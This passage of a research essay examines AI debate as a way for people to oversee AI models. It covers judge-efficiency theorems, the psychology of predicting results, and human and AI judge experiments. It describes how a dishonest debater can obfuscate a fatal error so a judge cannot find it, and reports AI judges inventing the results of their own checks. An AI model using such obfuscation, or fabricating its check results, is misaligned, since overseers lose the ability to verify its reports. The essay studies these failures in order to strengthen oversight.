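A claim that can't easily be checked within one debate may still contain a smaller claim that can. In the museum dispute, the debaters might disagree about whether the original export permit mentions the statue, and a quotation could show who is right. The judge would still have to decide how much the permit matters to the moral question. Someone could also test the method behind the population forecast by applying it to data from 1980 and comparing the result with what happened. This would help the judge choose between the debaters' methods only if they give different results for the past, and two methods can easily give the same results for the past but different forecasts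 for 2080.

The slinky question that Barnes and colleagues avoided would pass, because the judge doesn't always need an explanation of the result.

### When the check leaves nothing to debate

Neither the birthday question nor a proof that a computer can check needs a debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a theorem about debates over computations that involve chance. They also formalized it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The constants in the Lean version are slightly different, and they advise readers to trust those if unsure.

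Debating whether that theorem follows from its assumptions would be a waste of time. A debate about using the method in practice could treat the theorem as settled and concentrate on whether its assumptions are true of real judges, which Lean can't check.

### Checking one step of a long argument

The theorem is part of a body of theory on how little a judge needs to check. Irving and colleagues' original result covered very hard problems, but it allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and can still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge also does little work.

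In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of a computation. The opponent then points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, however long the computation is. If the whole computation is correct, the opponent can only point to a correct step, and loses. If there is a mistake, an honest opponent can find it by following the computation, and wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft a model writes in training. Their worked example applies the protocol with a preset number of samples to a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One debater leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent objects, human raters supply the samples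 by considering only that study.

This method makes the linking claim easy to check, because everyone agrees in advance that one bad step invalidates the argument. The opponent also chooses the step, which might avoid the poor choices that judges made in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*.

The theory has two demanding requirements. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could fully check given enough time. The judge must also be right about the disputed step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgment is wrong on some questions. Judges can be wrong when the truth is counterintuitive. For example, a dishonest opponent could point to the correct statement that the bubble in the ice cube makes no difference to the water level, and the judge would call it a mistake.

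An executor might help with such a step. In the theory, the judge consults a source that represents human judgment but can also include search results, sensor readings and the output of other software. The weight of the overflow could then decide the disputed step, whatever the judge expected. A prediction-first check would suit this case, though the judge's prediction has no role in the theory.

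Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work more exactly. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that a judge must read to be sure of ruling correctly. The judge can read bits from the question or from the debate. To see how small this number can be, imagine a computation made of simple logic gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's stated output and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* gates, the judge needs at most

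log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the disputed gate and 3 more to check it, out of a transcript of more than a million bits. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

The paper's main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This number can't be much lower, because a judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits when the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question.

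These results measure bits, not minutes of a person's attention. They assume debaters with unlimited computing power and don't count the effort of writing or searching the transcript. A logic gate is also a poor model of a step that people find counterintuitive, since anyone can look up a gate's correct output. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also looks for protocols that need few human judgments and represents each judgment as a yes-or-no answer.

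### When nobody knows which step to check

A single check is enough only if the opponent can find the bad step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater in their physics debates could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for the debater who made it. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater who has to argue that it is prime could pick a number X and claim that no prime below X divides RSA-2048, and that no prime between X and RSA-2048 does either. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which claim is false would be able to find the factors, and no known method does that efficiently for numbers of this size.

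The method also works in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for the subclaim, takes it as given, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the debater will eventually have assumed enough false statements to support it, without knowing which ones they are. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. Length doesn't distinguish these arguments from honest ones, which can also be long. Barnes and Christiano give two partial examples of honest arguments, each with about 30 claims and less than half of the reasoning filled in.

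Checking a few individual steps tells the judge little about whether a long argument is sound. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. The dishonest debater says that every step is certainly true, and the honest debater can say only that each has a 99.9% chance of being true. Their predictions hardly differ, so no single step stands out as a useful one to check. If the judge checks ten steps at random and all are correct, the likelihood ratio in favor of a sound argument over one with a single flaw is only about 1.01. To reach a ratio of 10, the judge would have to check 900 steps and find them all correct. A judge who has correctly predicted ten results in a row may still feel much more confident than the evidence justifies.

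*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a partial theoretical answer. One debater, the prover, splits the question into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to say which one is false. If one of 100 subclaims is false and the estimator can't tell which, it can give each a 99% chance. If the prover hides the flaw again by splitting the disputed subclaim into another 100 parts, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1 in 10,000. An honest estimator can therefore be almost right about every part while still saying that the whole is wrong. According to the summary in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, honest debaters can win this way with about as much computing power as their opponents, under stability assumptions, which roughly require that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

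Checking a debater's conclusion doesn't require finding the flaw in the argument. For example, a computer can quickly run a primality test on RSA-2048, which shows that the number isn't prime without finding its factors or showing which of the dishonest debater's claims is false. Similarly, weighing the water that overflows from a glass counts against a false argument about floating ice, wherever the mistake is.

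Some conclusions have no such test. An honest debater may know the answer only because it has seen thousands of similar cases, as an experienced doctor might recognize a disease without being able to explain how. It could offer its track record as the check. The executor would ask it similar questions with known answers, and the judge would predict how many it gets right. The linking claim would then be that the debater is as accurate and truthful on the disputed question as on the test questions, which is a strong assumption about a system trained to win debates.

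## Do people revise their beliefs more when they predict first?

Asking the judge for a prediction adds no evidence, so it is useful only if it makes people more likely to notice the result, remember it or change their minds because of it. Nobody has measured this with the judges of AI debates, but psychologists and science teachers have studied it for decades with students and members of the public. Their results mostly favor predicting, but the studies that come closest to isolating its effect found benefits that were less consistent and smaller than the largest ones reported.

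### Predict, observe, explain

Many science teachers use a routine called predict-observe-explain. Students write down what they think an experiment will show and why, watch it, and then explain any difference between their prediction and the result. For example, a teacher might race two balls along tracks that start and finish at the same points, one of which dips lower in the middle. The ball on the lower track wins because its extra speed through the dip more than makes up for the longer path. Students may predict that it will lose because it has farther to travel.

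Teachers ask students to explain their predictions because the explanations show what the students have misunderstood. In a prediction-first check, the judge gives only the prediction. Adding a sentence of reasoning would take little effort and would let the honest debater see which intuition to address, but it would also let the dishonest debater see which one to appeal to.

*Effect of the Predict-Observe-Explain (POE) Strategy on Achievement in Science Education* (Koyunlu Ünlü, 2024) combined 35 studies with 2,840 students in total. On average, the routine raised achievement by 0.98 standard deviations, which would put a typical student who used it ahead of about five in six students in the comparison classes. The effect was positive in all 39 comparisons, but its size varied widely, from 0.14, which is close to nothing, to 2.41, which is surprisingly large for a four-week course.

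A larger meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education*, covers 218 studies of three ways to replace students' misconceptions. One is cognitive conflict, in which the teacher shows students evidence against what they believe. The average effect size across all three was 1.10.

Neither figure isolates the effect of predicting. Students in predict-observe-explain lessons also watch experiments and explain them, and some of the lessons added games, animations or simulations. If such a class does better than one with ordinary lessons, any of these could be the reason.

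### Does predicting beat watching?

Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom Demonstrations*, came closer to an answer. They showed seven demonstrations, including the race between the two balls, to students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Each week, some groups watched the demonstration and heard the instructor explain it. Other groups also recorded a prediction first, and some of these discussed the result with classmates. The rest didn't see that week's demonstration. The groups rotated from week to week, so each student was in every condition.

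At the end of the semester, 122 students completed a test that described the same seven situations and asked what would happen and why.

| What students did | Correct outcomes | Correct explanations | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the demonstration | 61% | 22% | None |
| Watched | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

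Crouch and colleagues concluded that students who only watch a demonstration understand it no better than students who never saw it, and that predicting the result first improves understanding and takes only two extra minutes. But their significance tests compared each group with the students who hadn't seen the demonstration. The more relevant comparison for a prediction-first check is between students who predicted and students who only watched. Those who predicted did better by 7 percentage points on outcomes and 6 on explanations. Even if every answer were independent of the others, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about one time in nine for outcomes and nearly one time in five for explanations. The experiment therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that predicting helps more than watching alone.

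Students who predicted without discussion got only 26% of their predictions right in class. By the end of the semester, 77% of their answers about outcomes were right. The demonstrations don't explain all of this improvement, because students who had missed them got 61% right, presumably thanks to the rest of the course. In every group, students got far fewer explanations than outcomes right, so they often learned what would happen without learning why.

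Watching may teach so little partly because people don't always see what happens. Miller, Lasry and colleagues (2013), in *Role of physics lecture demonstrations in conceptual learning*, asked students at two large universities what they had seen, both right after a demonstration and several weeks later. About one observation in five didn't match what had happened. Students who had predicted the outcome, even wrongly, were roughly 20% more likely to observe the demonstration correctly. Students learned the underlying concept only if they had observed the outcome correctly.

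This benefit probably matters less in a debate, because a judge is unlikely to misperceive the result when an executor prints "67 wins". A video of a falling slinky would be easier to misperceive.

Where the prediction comes from may also matter. Smith and Holmes (2019), in *Seeing the real world*, discuss laboratory classes in which students work out the expected result from an equation they have already learned, then run the experiment to confirm it. These classes closely resemble predict-observe-explain, but earlier research found that they did not measurably improve students' knowledge of physics. Smith and Holmes suggest several possible reasons, including that handling equipment distracts students and that students take their predictions from the textbook, so the experiment never tests their own mistaken ideas.

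That explanation was untested when they proposed it. If it is right, a judge who copies a debater's number would gain little from predicting. That would be another reason to hide the debaters' predictions until the judge has made one.

### Why a wrong prediction might help

The leading explanation for why predicting helps is surprise. In *Predicting as a learning strategy*, Brod (2021) proposes that people who commit to a prediction are more surprised when it fails, and that this surprise makes them pay more attention to the correct answer, which helps them remember it.

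Some of the evidence comes from people's pupils, which widen briefly when they are surprised. In one experiment that Brod reviews, people answered geography questions. Their pupils widened at an unexpected answer if they had predicted beforehand, but not if they saw the answer first and then said what they would have predicted, which is called postdiction. Postdiction is a good comparison because people see the same facts and answer the same question in both conditions. In a second experiment, people remembered surprising soccer results better if they had made a prediction first than if they had made a postdiction.

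Doing another task before seeing the answer doesn't have the same effect as predicting it. When people gave an example of a fact, such as naming a migratory bird, instead of predicting how many birds migrate, their pupils reacted differently to the answer. *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”* extends the link from memory to belief. Among children who made explicit predictions, those whose pupil responses showed more surprise tended to revise their beliefs more.

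The surprise account fits an older finding called the hypercorrection effect, in which people are more likely to correct a mistake if they were confident about it. After learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia, someone who was sure it was Sydney is more likely to get the question right later than someone who only guessed Sydney. Butterfield and Metcalfe found this in 2001 by asking students trivia questions, recording how confident they were, showing them the answers and testing them again five minutes later. In a later study that Brod cites, people who had made confident mistakes also remembered irrelevant details of the correction better, such as the color of the text, which suggests that they were paying more attention to it.

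Hypercorrection is encouraging for debate, because a prediction-first check is meant for judges who are confident and wrong. But it doesn't show that predicting first helps, because everyone in those experiments answered before seeing the correction. Brod points out that the effect might also appear if people stated their belief and confidence only after seeing the correct answer.

Surprise also requires some initial confidence. Brod distinguishes a prediction from a guess, which people make when they know almost nothing about the subject, and guesses seem to produce little surprise. A judge who is sure that switching doors will win the car 50 times might therefore benefit from predicting first, while a judge who has no idea how often it wins might be no more surprised by 67 wins than by 50.

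The correction has to include the answer. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on testing and learning, telling people only whether they were right doesn't help much. The executor should therefore report that switching won 67 games, not just that the judge's prediction was wrong.

### Predicting compared with postdicting

Brod, Greve and colleagues (2022) tested memory directly in *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*. They showed 23 school students, aged 10 to 14, facts such as how many out of 10 animal species are insects. For 45 facts, the students predicted the number before seeing it. For another 45, they saw the number first and then said what they would have predicted. After each set, the students tried to recall the correct numbers.

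Predicting changed which facts the students remembered but didn't improve their memory overall. When they predicted, they remembered a number best if it was either close to what they had expected or very far from it, and worst if it was in between. When they postdicted, they remembered a number less well the more unexpected it was. Predicting therefore helped with the most surprising facts, which are the ones a prediction-first check is for, but it might not help when a check only slightly surprises the judge.

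The sample was small because a Covid lockdown stopped the experiment before it reached the planned 29 participants. In a second experiment, 28 university students predicted every fact and also rated their confidence. They showed the same pattern, more strongly for predictions made with above-average confidence. Nobody postdicted in this experiment, so it supports the pattern but doesn't repeat the comparison with postdiction.

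The first experiment also measured hindsight bias. The students' predictions missed the correct number by 2.36 on average, and their postdictions by only 1.63. The students hadn't known the postdicted facts any better, since Brod and colleagues varied which facts went into which condition.

This gap is the strongest support in these studies for recording the prediction before the judge sees the result, and it applies even if predicting doesn't benefit the judge. If judges behaved like these students, an auditor who asked them afterwards what they had expected would underestimate their errors by about 30%.

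People can remember surprising numbers for a long time. In *Surprise, Surprise*, Munnich, Ranney and Song (2007) asked 95 eighth-grade students to estimate figures such as the number of legal immigrants to the US per 1,000 residents. The students then saw the true figure (3 in that case) and rated their surprise. They tried to recall some of the figures about eight days later and others after 12 weeks. The more a figure had surprised them, the more their recollection improved on their original estimate.

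For 10 of the 16 questions, though, the students' later answers were on average further from the truth than their first estimates. Munnich and colleagues suspect that the students had forgotten the less surprising figures and were estimating again with less effort. The study shows that surprise is associated with better memory, but it doesn't show that estimating first improves memory, because all the students did so.

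### From remembering to believing

For a debate, whether people change their beliefs about the question matters more than whether they remember the result. A judge could remember that switching won 67 games and still think the true chance of winning by switching is half.

Vlasceanu, Morais and Coman (2021), in *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum*, ran the experiment that most resembles a prediction-first check. Participants rated how much they believed a set of statements, some politically charged and some neutral. One group then predicted evidence related to the statements before seeing the correct answers, while the other group just saw the evidence. Everyone then rated the statements again. The first study had 704 participants, and the second repeated it with 1,073 people chosen to match the US census.

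The further a prediction was from the evidence, the more people changed their beliefs. People who made large errors also changed their beliefs more than people who hadn't predicted. Both results held for Democrats and Republicans, and for statements that appealed to either party or to neither.

We would expect people who made larger errors to revise their beliefs more even if predicting had no effect, because evidence far from what they expected gives them more reason to change their minds. Comparing people who made large errors with people who didn't predict is a better test of predicting itself, but it may exaggerate the benefit, because some of the people who didn't predict would have been nearly right and had little to revise. Even so, this is the best evidence that predicting can change beliefs as well as memories, and it comes from large samples and a replication.

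In *Policy Shift Through Numerically-Driven Inferencing*, Munnich, Ranney and colleagues (2003) found that surprise can change what people want as well as what they believe. They asked students at Berkeley to estimate a US statistic and say what they would like it to be. The students then learned the true number and could change their preference.

Some of the students estimated the number of abortions per million live births. Their median estimate was 10,000, and the true number at the time was 335,000. Other students estimated the number per million women of childbearing age. Their median estimate was also 10,000, but the true number was 20,000. After seeing the true number, students in the first group who had accepted some number of abortions wanted a larger percentage reduction than before, while those in the second group wanted about the same percentage reduction. Most students who had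 wanted no abortions still wanted none, whichever figure they saw.

The underlying fact was much the same in both versions, so the size of the surprise probably explains the different results. But all the students estimated first, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if they had only read the numbers.

### When the truth agrees with intuition

Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, did include people who hadn't predicted. They asked 80 online workers about relationships between pairs of quantities, such as programmers' income and free time. Half drew the trend they expected before seeing a scatterplot of data, then saw their own trend next to it. The other half just saw the scatterplot. Most plots showed only nine points, and six of the 16 gave a misleading impression of the true relationship. The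 workers then described what they thought the true relationship was.

People who predicted first were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for those who did not. Of the correlations reported by those who predicted, 47.2% were false, compared with 53.5% in the other group.

The difference of almost 10 percentage points is weaker evidence for prediction-first checks than it looks, because the researchers invented the data and chose the true relationships to match what most people already believed. They had collected those beliefs from a separate group of 40 workers. If most people thought that famous actors raise a movie's rating, then they did in the invented data, so participants who relied on that intuition were right.

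Koonchanok and colleagues expected predicting to help in this way, by reminding people of what they knew so that a few odd data points wouldn't mislead them. They expected it to help most when the data were misleading, but they found no clear sign of that, so it is uncertain why the workers who predicted did better. If they did better because they relied on intuition, predicting could make a judge do worse when the truth is counterintuitive. The researchers themselves warned that stating a belief might anchor people to it even when the data are good. They also cite a study in which readers guessed the data in a story's charts before seeing them, and guessing had no significant effect on their attitudes.

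### When people stick to their first answer

Writing down an opinion can make people hold on to it. In Deutsch and Gerard's *A study of normative and informational social influences upon individual judgment* (1955), people judged the lengths of lines while the rest of their group gave wrong answers. Those who had written down their own judgment before hearing the others were less likely to go along with the group.

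In that experiment commitment made people more accurate, because the group was wrong. It would make a judge less accurate if the judge started out wrong and then heard the honest debater. The judge's prediction may be less vulnerable to this problem than the verdict, which the judge also records before the check. A judge who predicted 50 can't do much to defend that number once the program has returned 67, but can still defend the verdict by accepting the result and denying that it settles the question.

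Confidence may also affect the prediction and the verdict differently. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, people made two decisions in the same trial. If the first was wrong, high confidence made them more likely to repeat the mistake and low confidence helped them correct it, which is almost the reverse of hypercorrection.

The two findings could both be true, because in hypercorrection experiments the experimenter tells people the right answer. The executor similarly shows the judge the actual result of the check, but nobody tells the judge which debater is right. A confident judge might therefore readily accept that switching won 67 games and still be slow to accept the honest debater's conclusion.

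Some people don't adopt the right answer even after they learn it. In *Closed-minded cognition*, Sinclair, Stanley and Seli (2020) gave two groups, of 123 and 155 people, a list of statements that included common myths, such as that adding salt makes water boil faster. Participants said whether each statement was true and how confident they were, and then learned the answer. The researchers retested them on half the statements the same day and on the other half a week later.

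Most participants learned from the corrections, but those who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism learned less. Right-wing authoritarianism is how strongly people favor obedience to authority, conformity to social norms and hostility toward those who challenge them. On the same day, high scorers had particular trouble correcting mistakes they had been fairly or very confident about. People who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking corrected more of their mistakes. The relationships were modest, and conservatism itself made no significant difference.

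The larger studies by Bowes and colleagues, with 6,181 participants, found that conservatives revised their beliefs slightly less than liberals in response to evidence. PsyPost's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* reports that in the first study, moving one standard deviation toward conservatism or toward political extremes changed the result by less than 1.5 points on a 200-point scale. Choosing judges by their politics would therefore achieve very little. Open-mindedness might be a better criterion, though nobody has tried it with debate judges.

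Sinclair and colleagues also found that corrections of the myths participants had believed most firmly often didn't last a week. Earlier research had likewise found that confident mistakes can return after a delay, so hypercorrection may be partly temporary.

A judge who resists the result of a check will probably keep the same belief rather than become more convinced of the wrong answer. In an experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections reduced people's reliance on misinformation when skepticism was low and had no significant effect when it was high. They didn't backfire in either case. If debate judges react similarly, a well-chosen check will sometimes have no effect but will seldom make a judge's beliefs less accurate by itself.

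### What changes when the learner is a judge

The students in Crouch and colleagues' experiment heard an explanation from an instructor who wanted them to understand the result. A debate judge hears two explanations, one of them from a debater who benefits if the judge misunderstands. None of these experiments included anyone with that incentive. If surprise makes people pay more attention to what comes next, a surprised judge may listen more carefully to both debaters, including the one who is explaining the result away.

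Judges also need to remember less than students do. Crouch and colleagues tested students at the end of a semester, but a judge can rule within minutes, while the result is still on the screen. Most of the advantage that Brod and colleagues measured, and the tendency of old mistakes to return after a week, would then be irrelevant to the verdict. Both would matter more to someone who judges many debates, because a surprising result about floating ice helps in the next debate about buoyancy only if the judge remembers it.

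The experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues is more relevant to a single verdict because it measured beliefs soon after people saw the evidence. It suggests that a judge whose prediction is far off will move further toward the truth than one who is only shown the result. It is still unclear how much further, or whether a debater's skilled reply would erase the difference.

People can also learn the right response without understanding the reason for it. Franco-Watkins, Derks and Dougherty (2003), in *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem*, had people play a card game similar to the game show. Afterwards, the players were more likely to switch doors in the problem itself, but their estimates of the odds hadn't improved.

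A judge who had learned in this way would correctly advise the contestant to switch, but could still rule for the dishonest debater, who says that switching wins half the time. That mistake is harder to make after seeing a tally of 67 wins in 100 games, which shows directly how often switching won. The judge would still need the linking claim to see that the frequency in the program is also the answer to the question.

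## Do judges of AI debates, human and AI, correct their first answers?

In several debate experiments, judges recorded an answer to the debated question before hearing any arguments. They did not predict the result of a check. The experiments show how often judges who start out wrong end up right. They can't show what effect recording an answer has, because they had no comparison group of judges who recorded nothing beforehand.

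### People who start with the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues asked about ten discoveries and technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. A judge first chose between two general claims, for instance that engineers have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. The judge then chose between two claims that were more specific, gave a confidence rating, read a debate about them and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

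Of the 507 people in the five experiments, 92 judged alone and answered the same question before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 (about a third) switched to the right answer, while four of the 38 who were right (about a tenth) switched to the wrong one. Among the 45 judges who began with the false general claim, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

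Consultancy made its 80 human judges more confident but not more accurate. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helps judges answer related questions. Another 89 judges read a debate about one claim, then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. For example, after a debate about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

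Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers, because these judges were about as accurate after the debate as those who answered the question under debate. But the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

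*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied judges with stronger opinions: 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They judged specific factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Each group gained about 7 percentage points from debate.

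Confidence mattered more, since debate corrected 62% of the wrong first answers that judges gave with low confidence but only 33% of those they gave with high confidence. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, too, less confident judges gained slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. This is the reverse of the hypercorrection effect in trivia experiments, probably because these judges heard only arguments and never learned the right answer. If so, a check could help confident judges most, because it gives them at least one result they can't dispute.

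The human judges changed their minds readily but often couldn't tell when they should. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when a lone consultant argued for the right one, but judges who started with the right answer also switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

Letting judges look for evidence themselves doesn't necessarily solve this. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. They gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and revised the probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right.

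GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants' final answers were right on 73% to 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer it gave. When GPT-4 was wrong, the participants' research still made them more confident in its answer on average. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Recording a probability beforehand evidently didn't prevent this. The participants didn't have to say what they expected to find if GPT-4 was wrong, so they could count finding nothing as support. Suppose a layperson's search turns up a contradiction 20% of the time when the AI is wrong and never when it is right. Finding no contradiction then favors the AI's answer by only 1.25 to 1. A linking claim would make the judge consider this before searching.

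### What AI judges do with an objection

Debate had less consistent effects on the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 47.5%, roughly chance. Most of the others didn't change significantly.

Carro and colleagues think the stronger models had already learned the relevant facts in training, so debate had little to add. They suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. A check supplies new information as long as the judge can't already work out the result.

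Some AI judges were also instructed to believe the false general claim. With this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. The judges were told both to answer from that point of view and to change their minds if they heard strong enough reasons. The results may therefore reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how it revises beliefs.

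Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at how AI judges handle an objection. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker model, which cannot run code, then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy condition has no critic.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's separate scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge. In three pairings, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rebuttals.

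Elasky and colleagues then had Claude Opus read transcripts and note whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the pairings that benefited, the judge had done so in at least 91% of its correct verdicts after a debate. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the share fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate with gpt-oss-20B as the judge, and from 67% to 53% with Qwen3-4B. These judges tended to summarize the critic's words as testimony instead of verifying them.

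This suggests that debate works when the judge checks the arguments. But in the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was also no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, so even a careful judge might have gained little from the critic. Five pairings are too few to tell these two explanations apart.

### The tree problem

One of the programming problems gives an example of a useful objection. A program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree of *n* connected nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. A node's subtree is the node itself plus all the nodes below it.

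The proposer's program reported that a tree was impossible only when *s* was less than *n*. This limit is too low. The subtree of the top node contains all *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes has a subtree of at least one node, so the sizes add up to at least 2*n* − 1.

Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, concluded that the program met every requirement, and approved it. The program failed six of ten hidden tests. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum for the sum of the sizes in the tree. The judge derived this minimum again and traced a test that neither debater had tried, with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program accepts these numbers because 3 isn't less than 3, but the sizes in a three-node tree add up to at least 5, so the judge rejected the program.

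The critic's objection was falsifiable, so the judge could check it rather than only decide which model to believe. It would be easy to turn the objection into a prediction-first check. The critic would name the input, the judge would predict whether the program would report that the tree was impossible, and the executor would run the program on that input.

In this case the judge managed without an executor, but AI judges can also invent the results of their own checks. In another problem, the correct output for *n* = 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic raised this case but wrongly said that the program printed 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. There was no such rule, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence. A prediction-first check would have recorded the judge's prediction of 1 before the executor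 reported 4.

A stronger judge made the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct program because of a bug that didn't exist, even though the proposer and the critic agreed the program was right. It also gave two contradictory traces of the same example. Elasky and colleagues suspect their prompt encouraged this by telling the judge to construct its own counterexample. A simpler prompt improved that judge's verdicts after consultancy but made gpt-oss-20B's verdicts worse, partly because more of its answers were in an unreadable format. Telling an AI judge to verify claims is therefore a poor substitute for running the check.

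### Does predicting make an AI judge work harder?

An AI judge may not react to surprise as people do, and nobody has tested whether predicting a check's result improves its verdicts. But predicting could help in a simpler way, because the judge might have to work through the disputed step to make a prediction.

Models predict what a program will do much more accurately when they reason at length first. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested this with 371 programs that the models could read but not run. The strongest model, gpt-5.6-sol, predicted the output of shorter runs correctly 93% of the time when it reasoned at length and 46% of the time with minimal reasoning. On longer runs, it scored 77% and 33%. When it had to give the values of variables partway through a long run, it scored about 66% and 8%. A judge that has to name a number immediately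 may therefore be guessing, and its error would be a poor measure of what it could have worked out.

These figures also suggest that checks would help more when the run is long or the judge is weaker. If a judge can predict short runs with 93% accuracy, seeing the result will seldom add any information. The smaller model qwen3.8-27b, even with extended reasoning, scored 82% on shorter runs and only 44% on longer ones. On one complicated network routine, the best model got only 6 of 120 predictions right and the others got none.

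The judge doesn't need to write out every step of the program. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's Code World Model correctly predicted the output of short functions 94% of the time when it reasoned in ordinary language and 88% of the time when it wrote out the execution line by line, which took less than half as much text.

More reasoning is less clearly useful for the verdict itself. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models' first opinions steer their reasoning. An ideal reasoner can't know in advance which way further thought will move it, because if it did, it should already have moved. He and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

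change in belief = *a* + *M* × first belief.

For an ideal reasoner, *M* is zero. A positive *M* means that models tend to become surer of whatever they already favored. If *M* is 0.1, a model that starts out 50 percentage points more confident in a claim than another will, on average, shift 5 points further toward the claim.

When models reasoned alone, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. *M* averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for disputes about values, and telling the models to think critically barely reduced it. When a model debated a copy of itself, there was no significant effect on forecasts, but there was a significant positive effect in 11 of 18 tests on whether a conference should accept a paper. Forecasts were less accurate where *M* was further from zero.

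An AI judge may therefore do best to reason at length about the result of a check, where every step has a right answer, and less about the verdict, where reasoning can entrench its first opinion. This is an inference from separate experiments. He et al. studied the models' own reasoning, not their response to new outside evidence such as the result of a check.

Models seem to respond to such evidence in roughly the right way. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models estimated the probability of a scientific hypothesis as they received up to 16 pieces of evidence. On average, every model raised its estimate after supporting evidence, lowered it after contrary evidence, and changed it little after inconclusive evidence. But the models gave too much weight to early evidence, though less so when they reasoned before answering. In a debate, the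 early evidence would include whatever the judge heard before the check.

### Would a recorded answer anchor the judge?

Recording an answer can also make a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. They sometimes showed the first model its earlier answer and sometimes replaced that answer with "xx".

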